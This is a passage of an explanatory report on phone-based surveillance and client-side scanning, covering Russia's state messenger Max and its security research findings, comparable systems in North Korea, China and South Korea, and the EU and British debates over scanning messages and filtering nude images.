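The Russian internet company VK launched Max as a messenger in March 2025, and the app now also handles payments, digital identity and government services. Since September 2025, Russian law has required Max to be preinstalled on every smartphone and tablet sold in the country. By April 2026 it reached 68 million people on an average day, more than any other messenger in Russia, according to Meduza's *You already know Russia’s Max messenger spies on users* (2026).

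The authorities made rival apps harder to use while promoting Max. *Don't Trust the Super-App* (Priyanka, Ortwein and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Michigan, compared some of these restrictions with installs of Max from Google's app store. The dates of the full blocks come from InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026).

| Date | What the authorities did to rival apps | Installs of Max per day |
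|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Blocked Signal | Max did not exist yet |
| August 2025 | Restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram | About 823,000 |
| November and December 2025 | Disrupted Telegram and restricted other foreign apps, including FaceTime | About 480,000 |
| February 2026 | Blocked WhatsApp | No separate figure |
| March 2026 | Began mass blocking of Telegram | Nearly 2.9 million at the peak |

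The timing can't show how many people moved to Max because of the blocks alone, since schools began transferring their chats to it in August 2025 and public institutions were pushing their staff to use it in March 2026. The figures also leave out copies that came with new phones.

Many people still get around the blocks with a VPN, which sends a phone's traffic through a computer elsewhere. By mid-April 2026, people in Russia could reach Telegram only with a VPN or a similar tool, but it still had nearly 88 million users there that month, according to Meduza. In October, WhatsApp's Russian audience on Android phones grew for the first time since the blocks began, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026).

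### What Max did while researchers watched

InterSecLab, a digital security laboratory, studied the Android version of Max for nine weeks between March and May 2026. Max is hard to analyse because it uses its own message format and Russian state cryptography, and it shuts down when it detects analysis tools. The cryptography is supplied by a company licensed by the FSB, Russia's security service. The researchers captured data inside the app just before Max encrypted it, then looked for the code that had produced that data.

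They found that Max has no end-to-end encryption, so VK's servers can read every message. Telegram's "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted, but Max's only delete messages on a timer, as Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils* (2026) points out. RKS Global's *Исследователи* (2026) adds that Russian law requires registered services to store messages for up to six months and records of who contacted whom for up to three years, and to give both to the security agencies on request. The state therefore doesn't need a scanner on the phone to read what people write in Max.

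Max also sent VK data beyond what users wrote in messages. When InterSecLab registered a new account, the app uploaded the phone's whole address book, with names and numbers that VK could read. This gives VK the details of people who have never used Max, so refusing to install the app doesn't keep someone out of VK's records.

When VK has turned on the relevant setting, Max reports on the phone's connection each time the app opens or goes into the background. The report contains the phone's public internet address and mobile carrier, whether a VPN is running, and whether the phone can reach certain services. Those services included Telegram and WhatsApp until journalists and researchers publicized this in March 2026. VK could use the reports to learn which blocks were working and who was getting around them, though InterSecLab doesn't say that VK has done so.

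A second, concealed channel takes a list of internet addresses from VK's server and tests each one from the user's phone. It ran 19 times on the test phones. One address belonged to Apple's notification service and appeared nowhere in the app's code, so it must have come from the server. In effect, VK can use its customers' phones to test any internet address it chooses.

When the researchers tried to reply to a message in Max with a VPN running, the app showed a full-screen notice that they couldn't dismiss, telling them to turn the VPN off. People who use a VPN to read independent news have to turn it off before they can write to their child's school. InterSecLab found that running the VPN on a home router gets round the check, because Max looks for one only on the phone.

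Ordinary users can monitor one another through Max too. A user who enters another person's phone number gets that account's identifier, display name and creation date, even if the two have no connection. In InterSecLab's test, VK's servers began sending the other person's online status within 1.2 seconds and continued for more than 15 minutes. The person looked up received no notice.

### Settings for one account at a time

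InterSecLab found that VK can change what Max does for a single account from its servers, without an update or anything visible on the screen. It considers this the report's most important technical finding. The settings control VPN detection, network tests, extra logging, transcription of voice messages and which outside services may receive the user's identity. The same version of Max may therefore behave quite differently for two people without either being able to tell.

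Levy and Robinson had argued that researchers who took an app apart would soon find automatic reporting. With Max, researchers can find a function in the code, but they can't find out whose phone is running it. VK can also change which phones run it without sending an update, so an app store's review of updates wouldn't catch the change. Under its 2021 plan, since abandoned, Apple at least promised to use the same list on every iPhone and publish a fingerprint of it that users could check.

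In September 2025 the research group RKS Global tested Max for two days on a newly reset iPhone and Google Pixel and found that it did not automatically monitor users (www1.ru, 2025). That result offers little reassurance now, because Max may have changed over the following months and could have behaved differently for other accounts even then.

InterSecLab distinguishes behavior it observed from capabilities it found only in the code. For example, Max contains a component that can list every app on a phone, but in version 26.12.0, which InterSecLab tested, the component never started and lacked a permission it needed. RKS Global had reported in April 2026 that Max sent this list to VK. The two groups may have examined different versions, but InterSecLab's result is better evidence for the version it tested because its researchers ran the app and watched its traffic.

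They also corrected an earlier analysis, which had reported that Max hashes phone numbers from the address book before uploading them. The routine in question only puts the numbers into a standard format. The two operations are easy to confuse when reading code, which is a reason for caution about claims that rest on code alone.

In May 2026 a programmer writing under a pseudonym on Habr, a Russian technology site, reported that VK's server can make its messaging app, Max, stop checking the security of its connection. Whoever controls the network, such as a mobile carrier or the communications regulator, could then read the user's messages and passwords. The programmer also found a screen that can force people to update Max from VK's own site, which would let VK keep changing the Android app even if Google removed it from its store.

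TechNadu's *Russian Researcher Alleges MAX App Includes Surveillance Features, VPN Detection Capabilities* reports that the programmer raised at least 15 concerns, including that Max may be able to record audio, erase messages and create fake chats. Max's press office called the analysis "fake" and said that all user data was "reliably protected".

InterSecLab found no evidence that VK or the Russian state had used any of these functions against a particular person. However, the researchers could observe only their own accounts, so they could have missed such use against other people.

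### Banks, schools and clinics inside Max

The Michigan-led study examined a different part of Max, its mini-apps. These are small programs that other organisations can offer inside Max, as they do inside China's WeChat. Android treats Max and all its mini-apps as one app, so its barrier between apps doesn't protect the mini-apps from Max. Priyanka and colleagues asked what Max could do to a mini-app if VK chose, or was forced, to exploit this.

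They opened 90 mini-apps, including ones from banks, health services and the government, and recorded what passed through Max. The Russian version of Max worked only after they sent its traffic through a computer in Russia, set the phone's clock to Moscow time and removed the SIM card. The version in Google's store differed mainly in its cryptography.

The researchers then simulated an attack by running commands from within Max to take screenshots of mini-apps. They succeeded in 31 of 35 attempts, without special permission or any warning to the user. The screenshots included half-typed searches and login details not yet submitted. Repeated screenshots can reveal even a password that the app covers with dots, presumably because phones briefly show each character as the user types it.

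Other data passes through Max in normal use. Every mini-app tested stored its data through Max, although each could have stored it directly. Max therefore received the key that keeps a parent logged in to the federal school portal. A test search for a trip exposed the flight number, the dates, the number of travellers and the name of a hotel to Max. Max also supplies the details that identify the user to a mini-app, so it could impersonate a particular person to a bank or clinic.

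Max can also insert its own code into a mini-app. The researchers saw it do so for ordinary purposes, namely to share files, time page loads and answer the mini-app's requests, but Android does not limit it to these.

| Function of Max | InterSecLab | Priyanka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting VPNs | Watched Max refuse to send a message | Watched Max check for one during setup |
| Reading messages | Captured them before encryption and found no protection from VK | Did not focus on messages |
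| Reading data from mini-apps | Found that VK controls which services receive a user's identity | Recorded logins, stored data and web addresses passing through Max |
| Taking screenshots of mini-apps | No result in its published summary | Took them by running commands inside Max, but never saw Max do so itself |

Both studies found that Max can do much more than the researchers saw it do. Priyanka and colleagues show that the app can read this data on the phone, but they don't show that VK collects all of it. Their findings also apply outside Russia, because any app that hosts mini-apps in this way can do the same. Earlier research found WeChat tracking its users across mini-apps on a very large scale.

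They want Android to tell users when such an app captures an image of a mini-app, to keep records that the app can't alter, and to let users block the app's internet access. These changes would give Google more control over what Max can do. Veale and his colleagues worry about the power of device makers, but in this case that power would protect people from a state.

### The speech model in Max

The Habr analysis described a neural network inside Max that could recognise speech in real time. According to Meduza, the network could identify a speaker by voice, pick out particular words and write transcripts, and the app stored recordings unencrypted. *Russia’s State-Mandated Max Messenger Reportedly Hides Powerful Tracking Tools* (Kohanets, 2026), published by a Ukrainian outlet, adds that for each match the app would send a confidence score to VK's server, while the word itself would stay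 on the phone.

If that description is right, Max contained the main parts of a client-side scanning system for audio: a model on the phone, a target that someone else had chosen, and a reporting channel. None of these accounts includes a recording of the system processing a real conversation.

VK had already denied a similar report in April. The company told the state news agency TASS that Max uses machine learning in calls to judge connection quality and adjust the settings. That is a common use of machine learning, but it doesn't explain why a model would need to recognise words or voices. Captions or voice commands might explain it. The analysis gives better evidence of what the code could do than of VK's reasons for including it.

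InterSecLab's findings partly support this. In the code of the app version it tested, live call audio goes to a model on the phone. VK sends that model from its servers and can replace it without updating the app, so it could swap a harmless noise-reduction model for one that detects names. But InterSecLab describes this path only from the code, and its published summary does not say what the model was for.

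The Habr programmer reported that VK removed the speech features in version 26.16.0, released on 14 May. InterSecLab had tested the older version 26.12.0, so its September report doesn't show that the features returned. Researchers would need to examine the current app to check, and if they found no speech features, that result would again apply only to the accounts they used.

### Whether Russians can refuse Max

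People can leave Max unopened on a new phone, but schools, employers and public services press them to use it. InterSecLab reports that people in Russia and the occupied parts of Ukraine increasingly need it to deal with the state, even to enrol a child in school. In May 2026 Russia's four largest mobile carriers agreed to send login codes and service messages through Max, although people can still get them by text message.

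Some people carry two phones and keep Max on only one, as CPJ's *Russian independent journalists fear MAX app, new online restrictions will hinder reporting* (2026) describes. Officials reportedly do the same. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions fake versions of Max that only display an error message, so employees can tell their boss the app won't start. InterSecLab suggests using a separate phone or a separate profile on an Android phone. This can keep Max away from people's other data, but it doesn't hide their Max messages from VK.

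The Carnegie Endowment also thinks that some fears about Max are exaggerated. For instance, the state doesn't need Max to track an activist's location, because it can already do so through records from mobile phone masts. Max adds more to what the state can learn about people's contacts, conversations and VPN use. In September 2026 VK changed its privacy policy to cover which channels people view and join, and how they react to posts, according to The Moscow Times' *«Передает данные ФСБ». Госмессенджер Max начал следить за лайками и комментариями россиян* (2026).

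Apple removed Max from its App Store in June 2026, citing unspecified international sanctions. The Russian authorities deny that Max is a surveillance tool and have so far kept the requirement to preinstall it. India's government, by contrast, dropped its own order for a state app within days.

### Screenshots on a North Korean phone

The BBC examined a phone that the Seoul-based news organisation Daily NK had smuggled out of North Korea in late 2024. The phone took a screenshot every five minutes and saved it as a file that the owner could see but only the authorities could open. *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information* (Nolan, 2025) reports this from the BBC's account.

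The phone also changed what its owner wrote. If someone typed "oppa", a Korean word for an older brother that South Koreans also use for a boyfriend, the phone replaced it with "comrade" and warned that "oppa" was only for siblings. It replaced the word for South Korea with "puppet state". A phone can do this without AI, using a short list of words and replacements.

The phone had no internet access, so officials presumably have to get hold of it, or connect it to something, before they can see the screenshots. That makes the system slower than Max, but it is also harder to escape because it records the whole screen whatever app is open. An owner who can't open the files probably can't turn the feature off either, though Nolan does not describe anyone trying. The evidence comes from one phone and doesn't show how often officials look at the screenshots.

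Even if officials rarely look at the pictures, owners may behave differently because they can see the files and can't know which ones someone will open.

### Word lists, fraud warnings and police work in China

YY, a Chinese video and chat service, has come closest to the kind of scanner that Abelson and colleagues warned about. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) summarises an earlier examination of YY's program, which kept three regularly updated lists of forbidden words on the user's device. If a chat contained a listed word, the program sent the censored text to a server, along with the identities of the sender and recipient.

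This is client-side scanning without AI. People who knew or guessed a listed word could use other words instead. Those who knew about the check could escape it entirely only by leaving YY.

It is less clear how directly the state controlled the lists. Zhang and Sastry do not say who wrote YY's. They cite research showing that publishers of Chinese mobile games mostly kept their own lists, though it is uncertain whether the government supplied any of the words. A state can get this kind of monitoring without supplying software or a list if companies expect punishment for what their users say.

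In 2021 China's Ministry of Public Security launched an anti-fraud app. It warns people about suspicious websites, calls and programs, and can report suspicious calls and messages to the police. According to its description, the app draws on a database of 3.8 million fraudulent websites and half a million apps. To register, people gave their real names, identity numbers and phone numbers. The app could see their call logs and which phone mast they were using.

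Comparing a number or a web address with a database doesn't require AI, and Zhang and Sastry describe none in the app. They also cite no proof that the police used it for anything except fighting fraud. National rules made installing the app voluntary, but some local governments pressed residents and students to install it, and it became one of the ten most downloaded apps in the country. Google's scam-call warning has a similar purpose, but it keeps the contents of the call on the phone.

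*China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes an app that ran on the phones of police officers in Xinjiang, a region with a large Muslim population, and connected them to a central surveillance system. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the app with the German security firm Cure53. Officers used it to enter residents' personal details and report people they found suspicious, and the system sent them instructions to investigate others.

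In some of those investigations, officers checked a resident's phone for any of 51 suspicious tools, including VPNs and WhatsApp. They did the work of a scanner, one phone at a time. Residents could not avoid the check by deleting an app, and refusing to hand over a phone could itself look suspicious. The rules that Human Rights Watch reconstructed were often simple. For example, the system could flag someone for using an unusual amount of electricity or driving a car registered to another person.

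### South Korea's filters for teenagers

Democracies have also required software on phones. In 2015 South Korea ordered telecommunications companies to install a filter on every phone they sold to someone under 19. The stated aim was to block material that the authorities considered harmful, which a phone can do without sending a report to anyone. Zhang and Sastry list the mandate among systems that support surveillance, but they do not describe what data the filters sent out or say that any used AI.

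A law that requires phones to block certain content can still lead to reports on the user if companies comply by using apps that also send information to parents or a server. Russia's and South Korea's rules differ greatly in purpose and in whom they cover, but both made the seller responsible for getting the software onto the phone, so nobody had to persuade each owner to install it.

### How the systems compare

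| System | What runs on the phone | What leaves it | AI on the phone | Can people refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max, Russia | Messenger, VPN check, network tests | Messages, contacts and network reports | A speech model in the code of earlier versions | Yes, but they lose access to some services |
| North Korean phone | Screenshots and word replacement | Apparently nothing until officials have the phone | None reported | Probably not |
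| YY, China | Search for listed words | Matching text and both users' identities | None | Only by leaving YY |
| Anti-fraud app, China | Warnings about calls, sites and apps | Registration details and reports to the police | None reported | Officially yes, despite local pressure |
| Police app, Xinjiang | Forms and instructions, on officers' phones | Details about residents | None needed for the known rules | No |
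| Filter for minors, South Korea | Blocking of harmful material | Not described by Zhang and Sastry | None reported | The law gave sellers no choice |

These cases are strong evidence that governments will monitor people on their phones when they can, but poor evidence that they needed on-device AI to do it. YY used a list of words, North Korea's phone used a timer, and Max sends its most valuable information to VK.

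Open Technology Fund's *Phase II Iranian Msgs Apps Report* (2024) found no evidence that three Iranian messaging apps used AI on the phone to analyse messages or photos. It concluded that any filtering probably happened on the apps' servers, which could read everything. A company that can already read messages on its servers has little reason to put a model on the phone, where outsiders might find it.

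Examining a phone also can't show what AI a company or government runs on the data the phone sends. For example, VK transcribes voice messages on its servers, and testing the app can't show who searches the transcripts.

In October 2026 Rostelecom, Russia's state-controlled telecoms company, asked suppliers about an AI system that would analyse the voice calls of millions of subscribers and connect to the government's anti-fraud database. Its list of technologies included the messaging app Max, according to CNews' *«Ростелеком» проговорился о планах анализировать звонки в «Макс»* (2026). VK, which makes Max, replied that the requirements were technically impossible in its products. Rostelecom said it was only studying the market, and that its existing fraud warning is optional and keeps no recordings.

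### What a local model would add

A model on the phone would make the most difference where a state can't get the data any other way, or doesn't have enough people to look at it. North Korea's screenshots are an example of the second problem. A phone used for four hours a day produces 48 pictures, so a million such phones would produce 48 million. At one second each, about 1,670 people would have to work eight hours a day to look at them all. A small model could read the text in each picture and mark the few that mentioned South Korea, so an official would have to open only those.

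Microsoft's Recall already saves snapshots of a computer's screen and lets the owner search them. A state that controlled the operating system could use the same method but give search access to officials instead of the owner.

Collecting sound uses a lot of data. Speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second takes up about 7 megabytes an hour. If Max sent VK 16 hours of sound a day from each of its 68 million daily users, VK would receive nearly 8 million gigabytes every day. Users might notice the drain on their batteries and data allowances. A model that processed the sound on the phone and sent only a score, as the Habr analysis describes, would reduce each report to a few bytes. It would still need the microphone, and recent phones show an indicator on the screen when an app uses it, though users would expect to see that indicator during a call.

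The scores would contain many mistakes. If each phone wrongly detected a listed word only once a week, 68 million phones would produce almost 10 million false alarms a day. Nobody at VK could check them, since the reports wouldn't contain the word or the recording.

A score could still help in choosing whom to watch more closely. VK can already turn on extra logging for a single account without the owner knowing. It could have a model listen to everyone, then collect much more from the accounts with repeated matches. No published examination shows VK doing this, but the features InterSecLab found in Max are enough for the second step.

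A language model could also recognise new terms from their context. The people who wrote YY's lists had to know what to look for, and users could invent terms faster than the company could add them.

Even then, a model inside Max could normally assess only what people did in Max and its mini-apps, or what the microphone picked up. It couldn't read a Signal conversation on the same phone, because Android isolates apps from each other. A model built into the operating system could, so North Korea's control of the whole phone goes further than Russia's control of one app. Russia does not make the operating systems most of its citizens use. To build a model into them, it would need the cooperation of Google, Apple or the companies that build Android phones. Otherwise, it would have to persuade people to buy different phones.

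## Whether democratic governments have required scanning

Democratic governments also depend on companies to build scanners into people's phones, and they can try to pass laws that force device makers or messaging services to scan. The European Union proposed such a law in 2022 but has since backed away from much of it. Britain began with a request to device makers in December 2025, and by September 2026 it was promising a law.

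### How Europe's plan shrank

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a child sexual abuse regulation that opponents call Chat Control. It would have let authorities order a service to search its users' messages for abuse images and grooming. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, notes that the draft covered end-to-end encrypted content, which meant client-side scanning. An encrypted service would have had to check messages on its users' phones or give up its encryption.

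The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the regulation. Parliament settled its position in November 2023. That position would allow a search order only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judicial authority's approval, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Parliament also rejected scanning encrypted messages.

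The governments took two more years to agree. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reports that a July 2025 draft limited compulsory scanning to images and web addresses, while earlier drafts had included text and audio. On 26 November 2025 the governments approved a version without an explicit duty to scan. Campaigners played a part in this. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* (2025) describes three years of work with more than 500 member organisations against earlier versions.

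Some critics thought the Council had replaced the duty to scan with pressure to do so. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the campaign site Reclaim the Net, which argued that the text would reward or penalise services according to whether they scanned "voluntarily". A company that expects a penalty for refusing has less choice than "voluntarily" suggests, but unlike a company under a direct order, it can still weigh the penalty against the loss of its users' trust.

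The United States may also increase the pressure on companies without ordering them to scan. American platforms already have to act when they learn of child abuse material, and the STOP CSAM Act would expand their legal liability for it. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, Mullin (2026), who works for EFF, warns that Congress could pass the act within days as part of the annual defence bill and considers it a threat to everyone who uses encrypted messaging.

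### A temporary law that came back

Several companies already scan messages that aren't end-to-end encrypted. EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so the companies need an exemption to do this, and the EU first granted a temporary one in 2021. In March 2026, while considering an extension, the European Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown private material by a single vote, according to former member Patrick Breyer, whom Tsai quotes. The exemption expired on 3 April.

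Over 245 organisations signed a letter about the lapse of the EU's legal basis for detecting child sexual abuse online. Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026) said that Europe was switching off this detection and that companies would no longer be able to find abuse material on their platforms.

The effect seems to have been smaller than that, at least in Germany. Its federal police were still receiving over 500 reports a day in June, during the lapse, compared with an average of about 560 a day in 2024. Companies could still search public posts, because the exemption concerned private communications. Some may also have kept scanning private messages, and some of the reports may have been about material found before April. Without a breakdown of the June reports, we can't tell how much detection the lapse prevented.

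The exemption returned in July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported the extension on 23 July. Opponents in Parliament fell short of the absolute majority they needed to stop it, as Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* explains. Companies may now scan unencrypted emails, direct messages and cloud files until 3 April 2028. The regulation does not require scanning, and it expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications.

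Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, currently scan voluntarily, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). They can scan on their servers, so the law gives nobody a reason to put a scanner on a phone. People can easily avoid the scan by using an encrypted service.

### The talks set for 8 December 2026

The permanent regulation is still under negotiation. By June 2026 the Commission, the Council and Parliament had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of it, according to leaked documents that anoni.net cites. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that the Council wanted to let companies scan all their users, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects. A sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats, according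 to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

German diplomats described the governments' positions in a cable on 18 November, which later leaked. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others wanted to allow searches for both kinds of images but not grooming, and some wanted to allow searches only for known images. Parliament would accept only searches for known material, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. France's representative presented the exclusion of encrypted content as a concession to Parliament, which suggests that some governments were reluctant to exclude it.

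That concession is now in doubt. The German Bar Association warns that Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of December, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter traces this to a document that the French outlet Contexte published on 1 December. The association fears that the change would let companies choose to use client-side scanning. No company would have to scan, but a government could then press one to do something the present law does not cover.

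The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the final talks. Reuter, writing that afternoon, does not report the outcome and says it is far from certain that the negotiators will finish on 8 December as planned. The final text could combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader compulsory orders than Parliament wants. BriefTea's *Eu chat control laws move toward permanent private message scanning* summarises a column by Thomas Fazi, who says a leaked draft would let an administrative authority order scans of all users' messages without going to court. If he has read it correctly, the draft would bring back much of the 2022 plan.

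| Date | Text | Unencrypted messages | Encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Commission's proposal | Authorities could order scanning | Included |
| November 2023 | Parliament's position | Targeted orders only | Protected |
| November 2025 | Council's position | Voluntary scanning | No duty to scan |
| June 2026 | Provisional agreement | Still disputed | Excluded |
| July 2026 | Interim law | Voluntary scanning until April 2028 | Excluded |
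| Late November 2026 | Irish proposal | Permanent voluntary scanning | Explicit protection removed |

If the talks fail, the interim law stays in force until 2028, which would protect encrypted messages better than some possible agreements would.

### What child-protection groups want

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed, wants the EU to finish the regulation. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the IWF told the Irish government children's safety was at risk unless the negotiators agreed "without delay". In November 2025 the IWF said that matching known images was effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. Matching also spares victims some of the harm of having the same picture circulate for years.

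A coalition of children's rights advocates, quoted by the network Eurochild, wants the law to go further and has asked for a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming. Scanning for known images can't identify a child whose abuser has only just started taking pictures, because new pictures reach a list only after the abuse has happened.

The governments' diplomats also made practical arguments, according to anoni.net's report on the German cable. Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching at scale. The TikTok example is a good reason to search TikTok but gives little reason to search encrypted messages, because outside groups found the videos without access to private chats.

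Parliament's position has a real drawback for these groups. A judge can approve a search only after the police have a suspect, and scanning is one way they find suspects. If companies could scan only people the police already suspected, some of the British arrests that followed company reports would presumably not have happened.

### The scientists' objections

By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers from 34 countries had signed an open letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They support Parliament's position that companies should scan only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. The letter is the latest of several since July 2023. Researchers had also objected to voluntary scanning, as heise's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports, so the Council's retreat from mandatory scanning didn't satisfy them.

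The signatories first dispute that matching known images is reliable. They cite recent research, some of it on PhotoDNA, which found that the widely used perceptual hashes are less precise and less secure than their makers claimed. Offenders can evade them easily. An attacker could also construct images that match the list and use them to falsely accuse hundreds of thousands of people.

This conflicts with the IWF's account less than it seems, because a hash that works well on ordinary photos can still fail against a deliberate attack. A person who looked at one of the attacker's images would usually see that it was harmless, so the damage would depend on whether a company blocked the account before anyone looked.

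The signatories see no prospect of a system that reliably detects new images and grooming with an error rate below "a few percent". The German prosecutors' tests of research classifiers are consistent with that. The signatories also say that the authorities might keep innocent people's flagged pictures, names and locations for a long time.

The signatories' third objection is to scanning on the phone itself, known as client-side scanning, which they compare to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes and send the footage to the police. They expect less democratic governments to use such a scanner to find memes that mock them. They also say the latest proposal is ambiguous about whether it would permit client-side scanning, which is consistent with the Bar Association's warning about the missing protection for encryption.

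Parliament's approach would meet most of these objections by reducing the number of people scanned. If a judge approved searches of 1,000 suspects with 10,000 pictures each, a scanner with a 5 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag about 500,000 pictures. The police would still have a lot to review, but the pictures would come from people they already had a reason to investigate. The approach would not solve the technical problem of searching an encrypted account, because even a scanner that a court activates on only one phone has to be built into the app or sent to that phone.

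### Britain's nudity filter

The British government has announced a scanner that does not report to anyone, and the living-room comparison works less well for it. The government's December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls aimed to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images. Ministers planned to do this by working with technology companies rather than by passing a law.

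On 8 June 2026 the government began negotiating with Apple and Google. Three months later it gave up on a purely voluntary solution. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), published on 9 September, promises legislation based on three principles:

- Phones and other devices must prevent anyone under 18 from taking, viewing or sending nude images, in every feature including the camera and other companies' apps.
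- The filters must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
- A user can have the block lifted only by proving, through a robust age check, that they are an adult.

The British government is also considering a law that would require the apps children use to prevent nudity themselves. It credits Apple and Google with "progress" but does not describe what they offered. Apple's existing feature only warns a child about a nude picture, whereas Britain wants the phone to make the picture impossible to take or see, and to treat every user as a child until they prove otherwise.

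The government had no bill in September and gave no date for one beyond "as soon as possible". It said it would reconsider the need for a law if the companies solved the problem themselves, so it could also use the announcement as a threat in further negotiations.

The plan addresses the harm it targets more directly than a list of known images would. The government cites IWF figures showing that 91 percent of the IWF's reports of online child sexual abuse in 2024 included images that children had made of themselves. Another IWF service, which helps children get their own nude pictures removed, received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Some of that rise may be because more children know about the service. A filter in the camera could still prevent some blackmail, because the offender would never get the picture.

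To cover other companies' apps, the operating system needs access to images that are normally private to each app. Apple and Google could require every app to submit each picture to a classifier before displaying it, or the operating system could check whatever an app was about to put on the screen, including a picture in a Signal conversation. The announcement does not specify a method. Checking the screen would be harder for apps to avoid, and would give the operating system a general way to inspect pictures in encrypted apps.

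This would be client-side scanning, but the government does not propose reporting anything to the police or any other authority. A mistake would therefore be annoying but would not lead to a police investigation. If a classifier wrongly blocked one innocent photo in a hundred, a teenager who took 20 photos a day would lose about six a month.

The filter would pass Muffett's leak test if no record of its decisions left the phone. But an adult may have to show a company an identity document or their face for the age check. The records of that check would reveal little if adults used it for many purposes, but if they needed it only to lift the nudity filter, the records would amount to a list of people who wanted to see or take nude pictures. Muffett might still rate the filter red, because it would be compulsory for children and for any adult unwilling to take the check.

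Prime Minister Andy Burnham said of the plan that no country had required this before, but in 2015 South Korea ordered filters on phones sold to teenagers. The plan is new in assuming that every device owner is a child until a company has proof that they aren't.

### The power in the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 already lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. The act also provides for companies to report the material they detect to the National Crime Agency. The act is much closer to the European proposal of 2022 than the nudity filter is.

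Before issuing such an order, Ofcom must get a report from an independent expert, and the order must be necessary and proportionate. The technology must also be accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy that a minister has approved. During the final debates in 2023, the government told Parliament that Ofcom would not be able to require technology that did not exist, but the government kept the power in the act.

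Ofcom opened a consultation on the accuracy standards in December 2024, more than a year after the act became law. Ofcom cannot use the power until standards and accredited technology exist, and the standards may be difficult to meet for encrypted messages. Accrediting a classifier with an error rate of a few percent would expose Ofcom to the objections in the scientists' letter, but if it required the accuracy that PhotoDNA achieved in private tests, probably no classifier for new images would qualify.

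The act regulates online services such as messaging apps and search engines. It does not cover a phone's camera, which helps explain why the government needs another law for its filter.

| | EU interim law | Online Safety Act power | Planned British filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to scan | Each company | Ofcom, service by service | The law, for all devices |
| Where the scan runs | Mostly on servers | On servers or phones | On the device |
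| Encrypted messages | Excluded | Possible if suitable technology exists | Covered when an app shows or sends an image |
| Result of a match | Removal or a report | Removal and a report | The device blocks the image |
| How people can avoid it | By using an encrypted service | By using another service | By proving they are adults |

Other democracies regulate encrypted messaging without scanning it. According to anoni.net, India's rules require large services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or other competent authority orders it. Orders must concern serious offences, and the service doesn't have to reveal the message's contents. Each order gives the police information about one message, but the service may have to track everyone's messages to comply.

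### Does scanning always spread?

The European negotiations are evidence against the simplest version of the claim. Over four years, negotiators dropped a proposed requirement to scan encrypted messages, even though the Commission and many governments wanted it. Later drafts also made scanning compulsory for fewer kinds of content. Parliament, courts and campaigners can evidently stop a government from imposing the scanning it wants.

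The same history supports the narrower claim that scanning is hard to end once companies are doing it. The EU introduced its exemption as a temporary measure in 2021. Parliament let it lapse in 2026, but it was back within four months, and the Council now wants to make it permanent. Scanning has continued rather than expanded, since the exemption was not extended to encrypted messages in July, but the Irish proposal would remove the clause that prevents such an extension.

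The European Parliament rejected the assessment of unknown material by one vote in March, and in July opponents had too few votes to stop the exemption. Europe's retreat therefore depends on enough members of Parliament continuing to insist on it, and shouldn't be taken as a settled rule against scanning.

Within nine months, Britain's plan went from a request to a promised law, which would reach more of the phone than Apple's 2021 scan of cloud uploads. The phone's response to a match has not changed. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons also faces fewer obstacles to passing a law than the EU, where the European Parliament and national governments have to agree on the same text.

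Britain's filter would give a state much of what it still lacks to search the whole population. The law would put a classifier on every device, make it examine pictures without the owner asking, and stop children and unverified adults from turning it off. The state would still need to change what the classifier looks for and make it report what it finds. Parliament could openly require both in a later law. Ministers might also try a secret order, like the one Apple received over iCloud, although no court has decided whether those powers could be used to make a filter report what it finds.

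A country that had required a filter on every phone for ten years would be a much better test, particularly if its government had changed in that time. South Korea's mandate is the closest example so far, but it covered only teenagers. British legislators could reduce the risk in advance by prohibiting device makers from sending out any record of what the filter finds, including totals. None of the government's three principles prohibits this.

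## What happens to oversight of AI when models run locally

A nudity filter checks what someone has on their phone. Governments and AI companies also want to know what people do with AI models, because a model that helps a student fix a program can also help a criminal write malware. Most of this oversight happens on the servers that run cloud models. When someone uses a model on their own device, nobody else sees the request, which protects ordinary users' privacy but also hides misuse.

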